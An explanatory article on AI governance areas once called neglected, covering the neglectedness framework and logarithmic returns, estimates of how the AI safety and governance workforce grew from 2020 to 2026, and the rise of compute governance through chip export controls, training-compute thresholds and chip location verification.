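# AI governance areas once called neglected that later filled up

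## What does it mean to call an area of AI governance neglected?

AI governance is the work of deciding how people develop and use artificial intelligence, through laws, public institutions, international agreements and companies' internal rules. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, defines it broadly to include both laws and norms, and both existing and future AI systems. Catastrophic-risk AI governance is the part of the field concerned with laws, policies, institutions and company rules intended to prevent very large harms from advanced AI.

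Around 2020, people who worried about harms from AI said that almost nobody worked on governing computing power, testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, or giving governments the means to examine AI systems. By 2025, each of these areas had organisations, public money and a place in law or policy. A claim of neglect is a public statement, with a known date, that too few people work on an area. It usually also serves as advice to work in the area or fund it. Whether that advice follows from the claim depends on what the speaker means by "neglected". The word has a semi-technical sense in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money.

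### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems on three factors. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, lists importance (how much better the world would be if people solved the problem), tractability (how solvable it is) and neglectedness. The funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, devised the framework. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, turned it into a formula, which Robert Wiblin first published in April 2016 according to the EA Forum's *Problem framework* entry. In the current version, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, importance has become "scale" and tractability "solvability", and the three factors multiply:

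good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

Neglectedness is the last factor in the formula. One recruit increases a workforce of 10 by 10% and a workforce of 100 by 1%, so this factor equals one divided by the number of people already there. Solvability, the middle factor, used to be a loose qualitative score, but 80,000 Hours later redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

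The percentages cancel, leaving the quantity on the left. *Against neglectedness*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this as one of three fatal problems with the definitions of solvability and neglectedness: the formula only restates "good done per extra person", and the intermediate terms add nothing. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk that used a calculus version of the same formula, agreed that the factorisation is mathematically trivial but defended it because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. That seems right at least for neglectedness, since researchers can count the people working on compute policy but can't directly observe what one more would add.

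A person choosing a career wants to know the marginal value of their work, meaning what one additional worker or dollar adds, given the work already under way. Neglectedness is a proxy for marginal value, and the usual reason for trusting it is the low-hanging fruit argument. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*, written for beginners, says that the first people to arrive take the easiest opportunities and later ones are left with harder ones. But 80,000 Hours adds a condition that people often drop when they repeat the argument. Neglect is a good sign only where others are staying away for bad reasons, for instance because they place little value on the people the problem affects.

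### The logarithmic model

Diminishing returns alone do not settle how much better a small field is than a large one. For that one needs a curve, and the usual choice is a logarithm. Suppose N people work in an area and their total progress is

k × ln(N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that combines the scale of the problem with its solvability. One more person then adds k × ln((N+1)/N), which is close to k/N. The eleventh person, joining a field of 10, adds about 0.095k. The hundred-and-first, joining a field of 100, adds about 0.010k. So the early recruit contributes roughly ten times as much. Doubling the field always adds the same amount, about 0.69k, which means that ten recruits do for a field of 10 what a hundred recruits do for a field of 100.

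*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposes that, as a first approximation, progress grows with the logarithm of effort in any area made up of many unlike, one-off problems. Its examples include lobbying for a range of policy changes. A companion post by Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that a problem's difficulty is not strongly linked to the benefit of solving it, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Under these assumptions, there are about as many problems that take one to ten weeks as problems that take ten to a hundred. Solving the harder group takes ten times the work and brings roughly the same benefit, so progress increases by about the same amount each time total effort is multiplied by a given factor.

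Returns stay fairly close to logarithmic even if people choose their problems badly. Cotton-Barratt modeled workers spreading themselves equally over 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 for strictly logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

The empirical support is suggestive. Exponentially growing resources should produce progress in a straight line if returns are logarithmic, and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that drug approvals in the United States look roughly like that, though he was unsure that low-hanging fruit explained all of it. He also expected the law to break down at the very start and very end of a field. One study he cited, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors and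 found a logarithm in mature fields but a square root in young ones. That difference matters here. On a square-root curve, the person who joins a field of 10 adds only about three times as much as the person who joins a field of 100. Catastrophic-risk AI governance in 2020 was a young field, so the tenfold figure may well be too generous to early arrivals. (Cotton-Barratt did doubt that a count of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.)

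This also assumes that k is the same in both fields. If the crowded area has ten times the k, the newcomer's advantage in the empty one disappears. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, argues that the solvability part of k varies less than people think. Take as a baseline a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times more solvable would be solved after one doubling, and few such problems exist. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and most solvable problems look easier than that. So most candidates are within a factor of 100 of one another, while the scoring table that 80,000 Hours uses for neglectedness covers a factor of a million. If this is right, a headcount is informative. But the argument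 assumes logarithmic returns, and that assumption fails in many places.

### Where the model fails

Measures of neglectedness fail most simply when nobody works in an area, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and so is the percentage by which one person increases a workforce of zero. In practice, such an area is also hard to start working in. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, looked into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, problems that seemingly nobody worked on. He at first counted this as an advantage but came to see it as partly a handicap, because the first entrants have no body of knowledge to build on and no mentors, and they have to persuade funders to care about a problem the funders have never heard of.

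Some work also needs a minimum team. If a useful test on an AI model takes six specialists, the first five achieve nothing until the sixth joins, so the sixth adds far more than the first. Feng, another critic of the neglectedness criterion, thinks most real areas follow an S-shaped curve for reasons like this. Value grows slowly at first, then faster as each addition makes the others more valuable, and then levels off. He gives the example of an AI safety standard, which does more good as more places adopt it. A busier area can therefore be the better one to join if it is in the steep middle of its curve.

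A commenter on the 2022 tractability post argued that people should assume logarithmic returns only when they don't know the structure of a problem. The commenter's example was the COVID-19 pandemic. At the outset nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, yet increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, while an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal.

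There are also problems where order and crowding hardly matter. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a backyard, where each person hired removes about as much as the last. The important measure in such cases is the share of the problem that each dollar solves, which the post says the philosopher William MacAskill calls "leverage". *Against neglectedness* describes another type of problem, such as eradicating a disease, in which nearly all the value comes when the last part is done. Someone has to do the hard final stretch, and an hour of early work is worth no more than an hour of late work.

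A career-changer should worry most about an area that is empty because nothing useful can be done there. Cotton-Barratt mentioned perpetual motion machines, which hardly anyone works on and nobody should start working on, even though success would be wonderful. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a less clear-cut example. Few institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Counting only those institutes also leaves out biomedical researchers working on other things, who probably make most of the progress on ageing. A count of people who work on AI governance because of catastrophic risk similarly leaves out officials and engineers who do relevant work for other reasons.

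A headcount also shows only how many people work in an area at one time. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future, and suggests considering whether resources are growing or shrinking as well as their present level. It also tells readers to ask how likely someone else is to step in if they do not. For people who need years of training before they can contribute, the size of the field when they enter it matters more than its size when it was called neglected.

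### Four meanings of "neglected"

Cotton-Barratt preferred the word "uncrowdedness" because he found that people also use "neglected" to mean that an area ought to get more resources. In claims about AI governance, "neglected" can mean at least four things.

Calling an area neglected can mean that few people work on it. The natural unit for counting them is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. The number of FTEs is N in the logarithmic model.

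Calling an area neglected can mean that it receives little money. Funding and staffing often go together, and the 80,000 Hours scoring table in effect treats one full-time worker as equal to $100,000 a year. When the two measures differ, 80,000 Hours uses the one that makes the area look more crowded, so an area with 100 staff and $100 million a year counts as a $100 million area.

Calling an area neglected can mean that it has too few people with the right skills. Feng distinguishes funding gaps from talent gaps and suggests that AI safety and specialised policy work may lack qualified people more than they lack capital. Because money can move in a week but expertise takes years to develop, a talent gap can persist long after donors arrive. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* proposed modelling effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. In this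 model, if funding quadruples and talent stays fixed, each extra person adds twice as much to effective resources as before. More funding can therefore make a field a better place for a skilled newcomer. The effect is weaker if progress is the square root of effective resources, and it disappears if progress is their logarithm, because the logarithm splits the product into a sum.

Finally, "neglected" can mean that an area has too few resources relative to its need. This is a claim about how much society as a whole should spend, which Cotton-Barratt calls absolute priority. Marginal priority is what matters to a person choosing a career, and an area can be far short of what it needs and still be a poor choice for the next recruit. Almost every worthwhile cause could use more resources, so this sense of the word does little to distinguish one cause from another.

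People who call an area neglected rarely say which kind of neglect they mean. In an essay written at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group, Allan Dafoe called AI governance new and "relatively neglected" without giving a number. The rest of the essay suggests he had expertise in mind. He guessed that about 80% of the value of research in the field came from things other than the research findings, such as trained people, networks and credibility with decision-makers.

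How neglected an area looks also depends on how it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it, and that well-chosen narrow problems tend to rate as more pressing than broad ones. Thousands of people might work on AI policy while only five work on a specific topic within it.

### Three areas, and a test for "filled up"

Compute governance means monitoring, restricting or directing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. For example, a government might control who can buy advanced chips, or require a report from any company that trains a model above a certain size. Size is usually measured by the total number of FLOP used in training, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

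Frontier model evaluation means testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Developers or outside bodies typically test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops the science and standards for testing them. Several have dropped "safety" from their names. Work on these institutes overlaps with work on frontier model evaluations, which the institutes carry out, but an institute also gives a government its own staff and expertise.

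An area has filled up when it has dedicated organisations and funding, a place in law or company policy, and paid jobs. An outsider can check and date each of these, but can't do the same for marginal value. Organisations and funding indicate that somebody has already covered the set-up costs. A place in law or company policy means that people outside the original circle now have to act on the subject. Paid jobs mean that a newcomer can join without first persuading a donor that the work should exist.

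An area can fill up well before it becomes crowded. It is crowded when it has enough people and organisations that a newcomer adds much less than an early entrant did. A new law may even create more work in a filled-up area than there are people able to do it. Neither term implies that anyone has solved the problem.

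## How small was the field around 2020, and how much has it grown?

Nobody seems to have counted the people working on AI governance in 2020, when Allan Dafoe published an essay calling the field relatively neglected. Dafoe wanted the field to be a "metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, and he thought it should draw on subjects as different as nuclear deterrence and competition policy. A field that broad has no clear boundary, which would have made a count difficult. Later counts differ largely because people drew the boundary in different places.

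The nearest figure for 2020 is for technical AI safety, research on making the systems themselves safe. Vox reported that about 50 people worldwide were working on it full time.

### Sixty people or a hundred

The first estimate for governance came in January 2022, when Sam Clarke guessed in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long-term impacts of AI. He included anyone with that motive, from researchers trying to work out what goals to pursue to civil servants putting policies into practice.

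This makes a large difference at some organisations. A commenter on Clarke's post said that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, or at The Future Society, a policy non-profit, worked on AI for that reason. The commenter thought that such people were a larger minority at DeepMind and OpenAI, and a majority at the Future of Humanity Institute. Clarke agreed. So an organisation could publish a great deal on AI policy and add almost nothing to his 60.

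Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, has twice counted the people working in the wider AI safety field by listing organisations and estimating the staff at each. His 2022 estimate was about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and work on the field itself.

The figure of 100 was uncertain from the start. McAleese's first non-technical list added up to 93. A commenter removed staff who did not focus on AI safety, added two organisations that McAleese had missed, and got about 55. McAleese accepted several of the corrections. He deleted two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and cut his estimate for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 people to 4. But he kept the rounded total of 100, and he kept CSET at 10 although the commenter had heard that it had well under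 10 safety-focused researchers.

The commenter's estimate of 55 is close to Clarke's 60, and both writers tried to exclude people who work on AI policy for other reasons. Benjamin Hilton's estimate in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) is closer to McAleese's. Hilton estimated that 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, about three quarters of them on technical research, which leaves roughly 100 for strategy, governance research and advocacy. His 90% confidence interval for the total was 200 to 1,000, so the match with McAleese is weak confirmation. He also estimated, with even less confidence, that about 800 people worked in complementary roles.

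For 2022, then, 55 to 60 is a fair figure under a strict test of motive or focus, and 100 under a looser one.

### The 2025 count

In September 2025, McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the field had reached about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. Technical staff had doubled in three years and non-technical staff had grown fivefold.

McAleese found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then made what he called an intuitive guess at each organisation's staff numbers, based on its team page, LinkedIn presence and publications. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the fraction too. The non-technical list includes research institutes, government offices, company policy teams, forecasting groups and campaigners such as Pause AI. Its largest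 entries are the European AI Office, with 50 people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40. McAleese's summary gives a total of 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, slightly more than the 45 organisations and 489 FTEs in his published table.

As a second indicator, McAleese counted the researchers whose Google Scholar profiles carried the tag "AI governance". He found 45 in 2022, and by 2025 there were over 300. This nearly sevenfold rise doesn't depend on his guesses about staffing. But researchers choose their own tags, and this one could apply equally to someone who studies how banks should audit their algorithms and someone who worries about catastrophe. In 2022 he checked the 45 and found only about 8 who were not already at an organisation on his list. He reported no such check for the 300, so some of the rise may come from researchers in neighbouring subjects adopting a term that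 had become popular.

### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese put the growth of the non-technical field at about 30% a year. His own totals imply something much faster. Going from 100 to 500 in three years requires

(500 ÷ 100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.71

or 71% a year. At 30% a year, a field of 100 would have reached only about 220 by 2025. The technical figures have no such problem: 300 to 600 is 26% a year, and McAleese's fitted rate was 21%.

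McAleese took the 30% annual growth rate from a straight line that fitted his data for 2010 to 2025 well. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger, and no single annual rate describes it. The 30% is probably an average over the whole period. Only one entry in his table dates from 2010 (DeepMind, with 10 people), and growing from 10 to 489 people in 15 years requires 29.6% a year. If the number came from there, it mostly reflects how short the list was in 2010 and is a poor guide to growth after 2022.

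The curve has a second problem. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. When a reader objected that the totals for earlier years looked too high, he agreed, and gave DeepMind's technical safety staff as an example: the method puts all 30 of them there in 2010. (In 2022 he had used a different assumption, under which each organisation grew steadily to its current size.)

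The 2025 assumption makes a large difference when applied to McAleese's non-technical table. Twenty-five of the 45 organisations date from 2022 or earlier, and they have 294 staff between them. The method therefore implies a field of 294 in 2022, but McAleese counted 100 that year. It also implies 227 for 2020, which can't be right unless the field more than halved over the next two years. Growth from 294 to 489 is about 18% a year. McAleese's figures can therefore give annual growth of 18%, 30% or 71%, depending on which two figures are compared.

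### New organisations, new staff and new guesses

The non-technical count rose by about 390 FTEs between 2022 and 2025. Half of this increase, 195 FTEs, is at 20 organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later, so these posts did not exist in 2022, even if the individual estimates are inaccurate. Of those 195 FTEs, 85 are at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

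The other half is at organisations that already existed in 2022, and here it is hard to separate hiring from changes in how McAleese counted. For six of them, both his 2022 estimate (after the corrections) and his 2025 estimate are available:

| Organisation | FTEs in 2022 count | FTEs in 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | 20 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| Epoch AI | 4 | 20 |
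| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 15 |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 10 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | 3 |

Epoch AI, a forecasting group, started in 2022, so a rise from 4 people to 20 is easy to believe. The Leverhulme figure of 25 is doubtful, because a commenter who works there told McAleese that the centre covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of those people did work relevant to governing transformative AI. That would be about 6 people, close to McAleese's 2022 estimate of 4, so nearly all of Leverhulme's apparent growth would come from a change in who was counted.

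The commenter expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese replied that he might have overestimated in some cases and could lower the Leverhulme number, though his table still has 25. He lists 93 FTEs altogether at Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace, CSET, The Future Society and the AI Now Institute. If only a quarter of them belong in the count, his total for the field would fall by 70, to about 420, which is still about four times the 2022 count.

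### People missing from the list

Other commenters thought that McAleese had counted far too few people. The fullest criticism came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical safety group. McAleese had put the group at 10 FTEs, and the researcher put it at 18. He argued that the post counted only people working at AI safety organisations. Many people do safety work at universities and elsewhere without using the label, and some of them do little else. He also noted that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups, and that American "responsible AI" initiatives might belong on it.

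McAleese agreed that he had used staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He said he might add an "other" category for people outside them and asked for the names of missing organisations. Another commenter said social scientists now had a "gigantic literature" on AI governance, including policies to prevent existential risks. Coverage of company staff is also patchy, since the non-technical table lists OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic.

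A reader saw another sign of a possible undercount when comparing McAleese's two sets of technical estimates. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he put the number for that year above 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working in the field for years, he is probably still missing many today, and the true figure might be 50% to 100% higher than his. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also started assuming constant staffing, which automatically raises the estimates for early years. That weakens the reader's calculation a good deal, but the academics would be missing under either assumption.

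An undercount affects McAleese's estimate of the field's size more than his estimate of its growth. If he missed half of the relevant people in both years, the field is twice as big as he thought but grew at the rate he estimated. His growth rate is wrong only if the share of people he missed changed. That share may well have grown, since academics and companies with no reason to write about AI governance in 2022 had plenty by 2025.

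### Counts from 2026

No one appears to have published a headcount of AI governance for 2026. The closest figure is from Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), who estimates in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. She thinks the 2025 total of 1,100 might be too low because it covered only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. She does not say how many of the few thousand work on governance. She still calls the risks severely neglected, because the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

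Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similar figure to a reader of his newsletter, saying he was "pretty confident" that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people worked on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He thought many other key risks got less attention. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, that were still unpublished.

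Parmy Olson (2026) gave a much smaller number, for a narrower group, in her March newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She based this on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies, so it leaves out the think tanks, government offices and campaign groups that make up most of McAleese's non-technical list.

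The estimate rose from 1,100 to "a few thousand" because Qureshi was correcting for people McAleese had missed, so the increase is not evidence that the field grew between 2025 and 2026. It is also unclear whether growth has slowed. One commenter thought McAleese's curves were starting to flatten in 2025, but McAleese replied that this was probably because his data stopped in September, before the year's last new organisations had appeared.

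### How much growth is safe to assume

Clarke counted people by motive and McAleese counted them by employer, so the difference between Clarke's 60 and McAleese's 500 doesn't show that the field grew eightfold. An official at the European AI Office who has never thought about the long-term future would count toward McAleese's 500 but not Clarke's 60. Nobody has repeated Clarke's count, so nobody knows how many people would meet his test now.

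McAleese's two counts at least measure the same kind of thing. Taken at face value, they show fivefold growth from 2022 to 2025. His 2025 table on its own gives a factor of 1.7, which is probably too low because its 2022 total includes staff that older organisations had not yet hired. A middle estimate starts from the 2022 figure of 100, assumes that older organisations hired nobody, and adds only the 195 people at new ones, which gives 295, roughly triple. With government bodies excluded as well, the field still doubled.

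The number of people employed to work on AI governance at organisations concerned with AI safety very likely at least doubled between 2022 and 2025, and a three- to fivefold rise is plausible. If the number tripled, then under the logarithmic model, all else equal, a newcomer in 2025 added about a third as much as one in 2022.

That is an average over the whole field. McAleese sorted his non-technical list into categories such as "governance", "research" and "advocacy" rather than by subject, and none of them covers computing power specifically. A subject that grew from 10 people to 30 over those three years would only have kept pace with the field, while one that grew from 3 to 50 would have filled up much faster.

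## How did compute governance fill up?

Compute governance grew out of attempts to measure how much computing power AI systems use. On 16 May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. The computing power used in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold. The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, included an image classifier trained in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards.

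The text with the chart called compute "unusually quantifiable" and described new algorithms and data as hard to track. Most later proposals depend on that difference. In an update, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider more money for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming expensive, but it did not propose restricting access to chips.

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote *AI Chips* for CSET, a Washington think tank, in April 2020, when the US government was looking for ways to control the spread of AI. They thought general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for controls, but that hardware was a good one. Running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more, and the complex supply chains behind leading-edge chips ran through the United States and a few allied democracies. A companion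 brief, CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, cites OpenAI's 2018 analysis in its notes, so the measurement work reached the people arguing for chip controls.

Chip factories depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on factories, but Khan and Flynn (2020) pointed out in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that those factories needed equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If all three refused to sell it, they argued, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended keeping China dependent on imported chips and argued that control over chip production would help democracies ensure that people develop the technology safely and ethically. The argument therefore combined national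 security and AI safety from early on.

Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, came to the subject through an interest in catastrophic risk. In 2021 he spent about 300 hours on a series of forum posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, as a research trial with Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative. One of his two mentors worked at CSET. Heim called research on compute trends "fairly small" and thought a shortage of data might be why. This claim of neglect is narrow because it concerns measuring compute rather than governing it. On governance, he found more agreement about the goal than in other parts of the field, as people he spoke to wanted to restrict less cautious actors' access to compute.

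In a footnote, Heim said it was "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more tightly, perhaps classifying it as weaponry, "within the next decades". The United States imposed broad export controls on AI chips about a year later.

### Why compute attracted policymakers

A government cannot easily stop people from copying a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip is in one place and does one user's work at a time, as Heim explained in a June 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). A company would also struggle to hide the chips for a large training run. They have to be close together to exchange data quickly, and *AI hardware*, an 80,000 Hours career guide by Erich Grunewald, adds that big clusters use enormous amounts of energy.

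Few firms are involved. Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* names only two manufacturers that could produce the leading designs, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Nvidia, an American company, was the top designer of AI chips. American companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, according to *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. By regulating a handful of companies, the US government could affect nearly the whole market.

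There were few customers too. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 AI chips for months at a time. He suggested a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could tell a regulator who was using the chips and for how long without looking at the customer's work.

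Robert Wiblin objected that chips are in everything, so a rule about compute would annoy many industries that have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Heim agreed that controlling all compute would be hopeless, but said that the specialised data-centre chips used for AI probably made up less than 1% of all chips, and that replacing them with ordinary chips could take 100 times as many.

A group of AI governance researchers made a similar case to the British government in a submission to its *Future of compute review*. They argued that officials could monitor compute much more easily than data, algorithms or talent, and proposed tiers of oversight based on how much compute a project used.

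### Counting the compute in one model

A regulator can estimate the compute used to train a language model from the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data.

For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust the parameters, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. OpenAI accounted for it in 2018 by multiplying by 3. The two factors give the 6 in the usual formula:

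training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and imposes extra duties on the developer. The Meta model is nearly four times over this line. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, and the same model reached only 38% of that. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

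A second method can estimate training compute when the developer has not published these figures. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran, and the share of their capacity that the work used. OpenAI usually assumed that this share was a third. For the 2012 image classifier, the two methods differed by only about 7%. Officials who know how many chips a company has, and how long it ran them, can therefore check its claims about a model. This is one reason people who want rules about models are interested in tracking chips.

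The thresholds are only proxies for danger, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may not be capable of anything harmful, while one trained with less may be.

### The October 2022 export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced new limits on sales to China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called them the most expansive export control action in decades. Part of the policy had become public on 1 September, with news of restrictions on high-end chips from Nvidia and AMD. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* says that this partial disclosure led to weeks of confusion and criticism.

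Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the controls aimed to stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips and to make it harder for China to build its own. The second aim supported the first, because a ban on sales achieves little if China can make the chips itself. Heim was more confident about the limits on chipmaking than about the ban on sales, though on balance he favoured both.

BIS had to define an AI chip in law, and it did so by how fast the chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The limit for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, which covered Nvidia's A100 and its newer H100. Nvidia responded by making a version that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and went on selling to China. Any rule based on a number has this weakness, because manufacturers know what to design around.

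Heim did not expect the controls to have much immediate effect. China still had its older chips, and a developer could make up for slower chips by buying more. But if chips double in speed each generation, a company limited to the old ones needs twice as many to keep up after one generation and sixteen times as many after four, and its competitors are also building larger clusters.

The controls also left a large gap. The Congressional Research Service noted that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips from cloud providers, inside or outside China. The US government took four years to close this gap.

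### People and proposals from 2023 to 2025

Very few people were working on compute governance out of concern for catastrophic risk when the export controls arrived. Grunewald estimated in 80,000 Hours' guide that 3 to 12 full-time equivalents were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware in mid-2023 and 10 to 20 were doing other compute governance work, for a total of 13 to 32. He asked people in the field, tallied those he knew of and widened the upper bound to allow for others. He counted only people focused on existential risk who worked directly on these subjects, so his estimate leaves out most export-control lawyers and semiconductor analysts.

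By the test for a filled-up area, compute governance had its place in law in October 2022, when it still had perhaps a couple of dozen safety-minded specialists or fewer. An engineering student who read Heim's posts in 2021 and started a two-year master's degree would have graduated into an area that policymakers in Washington already took seriously.

Much of the research in this period was about how a government could check compliance. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to verify rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about its training run to show an inspector how it trained that model, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. A developer could then prove, without publishing its model, that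 it had followed a rule about training.

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Heim and many colleagues brought the arguments together in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They grouped the uses of compute governance into three categories: making AI development visible to governments, directing resources towards beneficial uses, and enforcing rules. They also warned that badly designed schemes could invade privacy or concentrate power. Around the same time, the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, on security features built into chips.

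These papers came from organisations that were now paying people to work on the subject. 80,000 Hours listed four Washington think tanks with people in the field: the Center for a New American Security, CSET, CSIS and RAND, which hired through a technology and security fellowship. Grunewald worked for a newer organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance* says the institute had a dedicated compute governance team.

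In 2025 Heim, by then at RAND, opened the second day of a conference in Washington. He said in *Day 2 Opening Remarks* that technical AI policy had been "more of a niche thing" when he started four or five years earlier, and that now 200 or 300 people had come to an event about it. Hardware engineers had brought physical chips to demonstrate.

The remark is good evidence that people were moving into technical AI policy, but that field is broader than compute governance. Heim's examples included tests of AI capabilities and the energy supply for data centres. Attendance is also a poor measure of staffing, since people go to conferences about subjects they don't work on. Nobody seems to have repeated Grunewald's count, so the number of full-time specialists in 2025 is unknown.

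The research gap that Heim identified in 2021 later narrowed. He and colleagues worked with the forecasting group Epoch AI on a database of more than 700 supercomputers.

### Tracking chips after sale

Export controls apply when someone ships a chip, so smugglers divert chips afterwards. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia can buy chips legally, relabel them, send them to China and disappear. Grunewald said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

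Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require makers of advanced chips to be able to tell where the chips are. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

Grunewald described a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which includes a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A circle of that radius around Kuala Lumpur does not reach China. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but could not make it look nearer without copying its secret key or defeating the check in some other way.

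The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month, arguing that its requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster added that they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

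The bill would allow site inspections or sworn statements from companies instead of signals. But Infobae cites a September 2026 CSET finding that signals would be the cheapest of the three methods, and reports that they are the hardest to evade.

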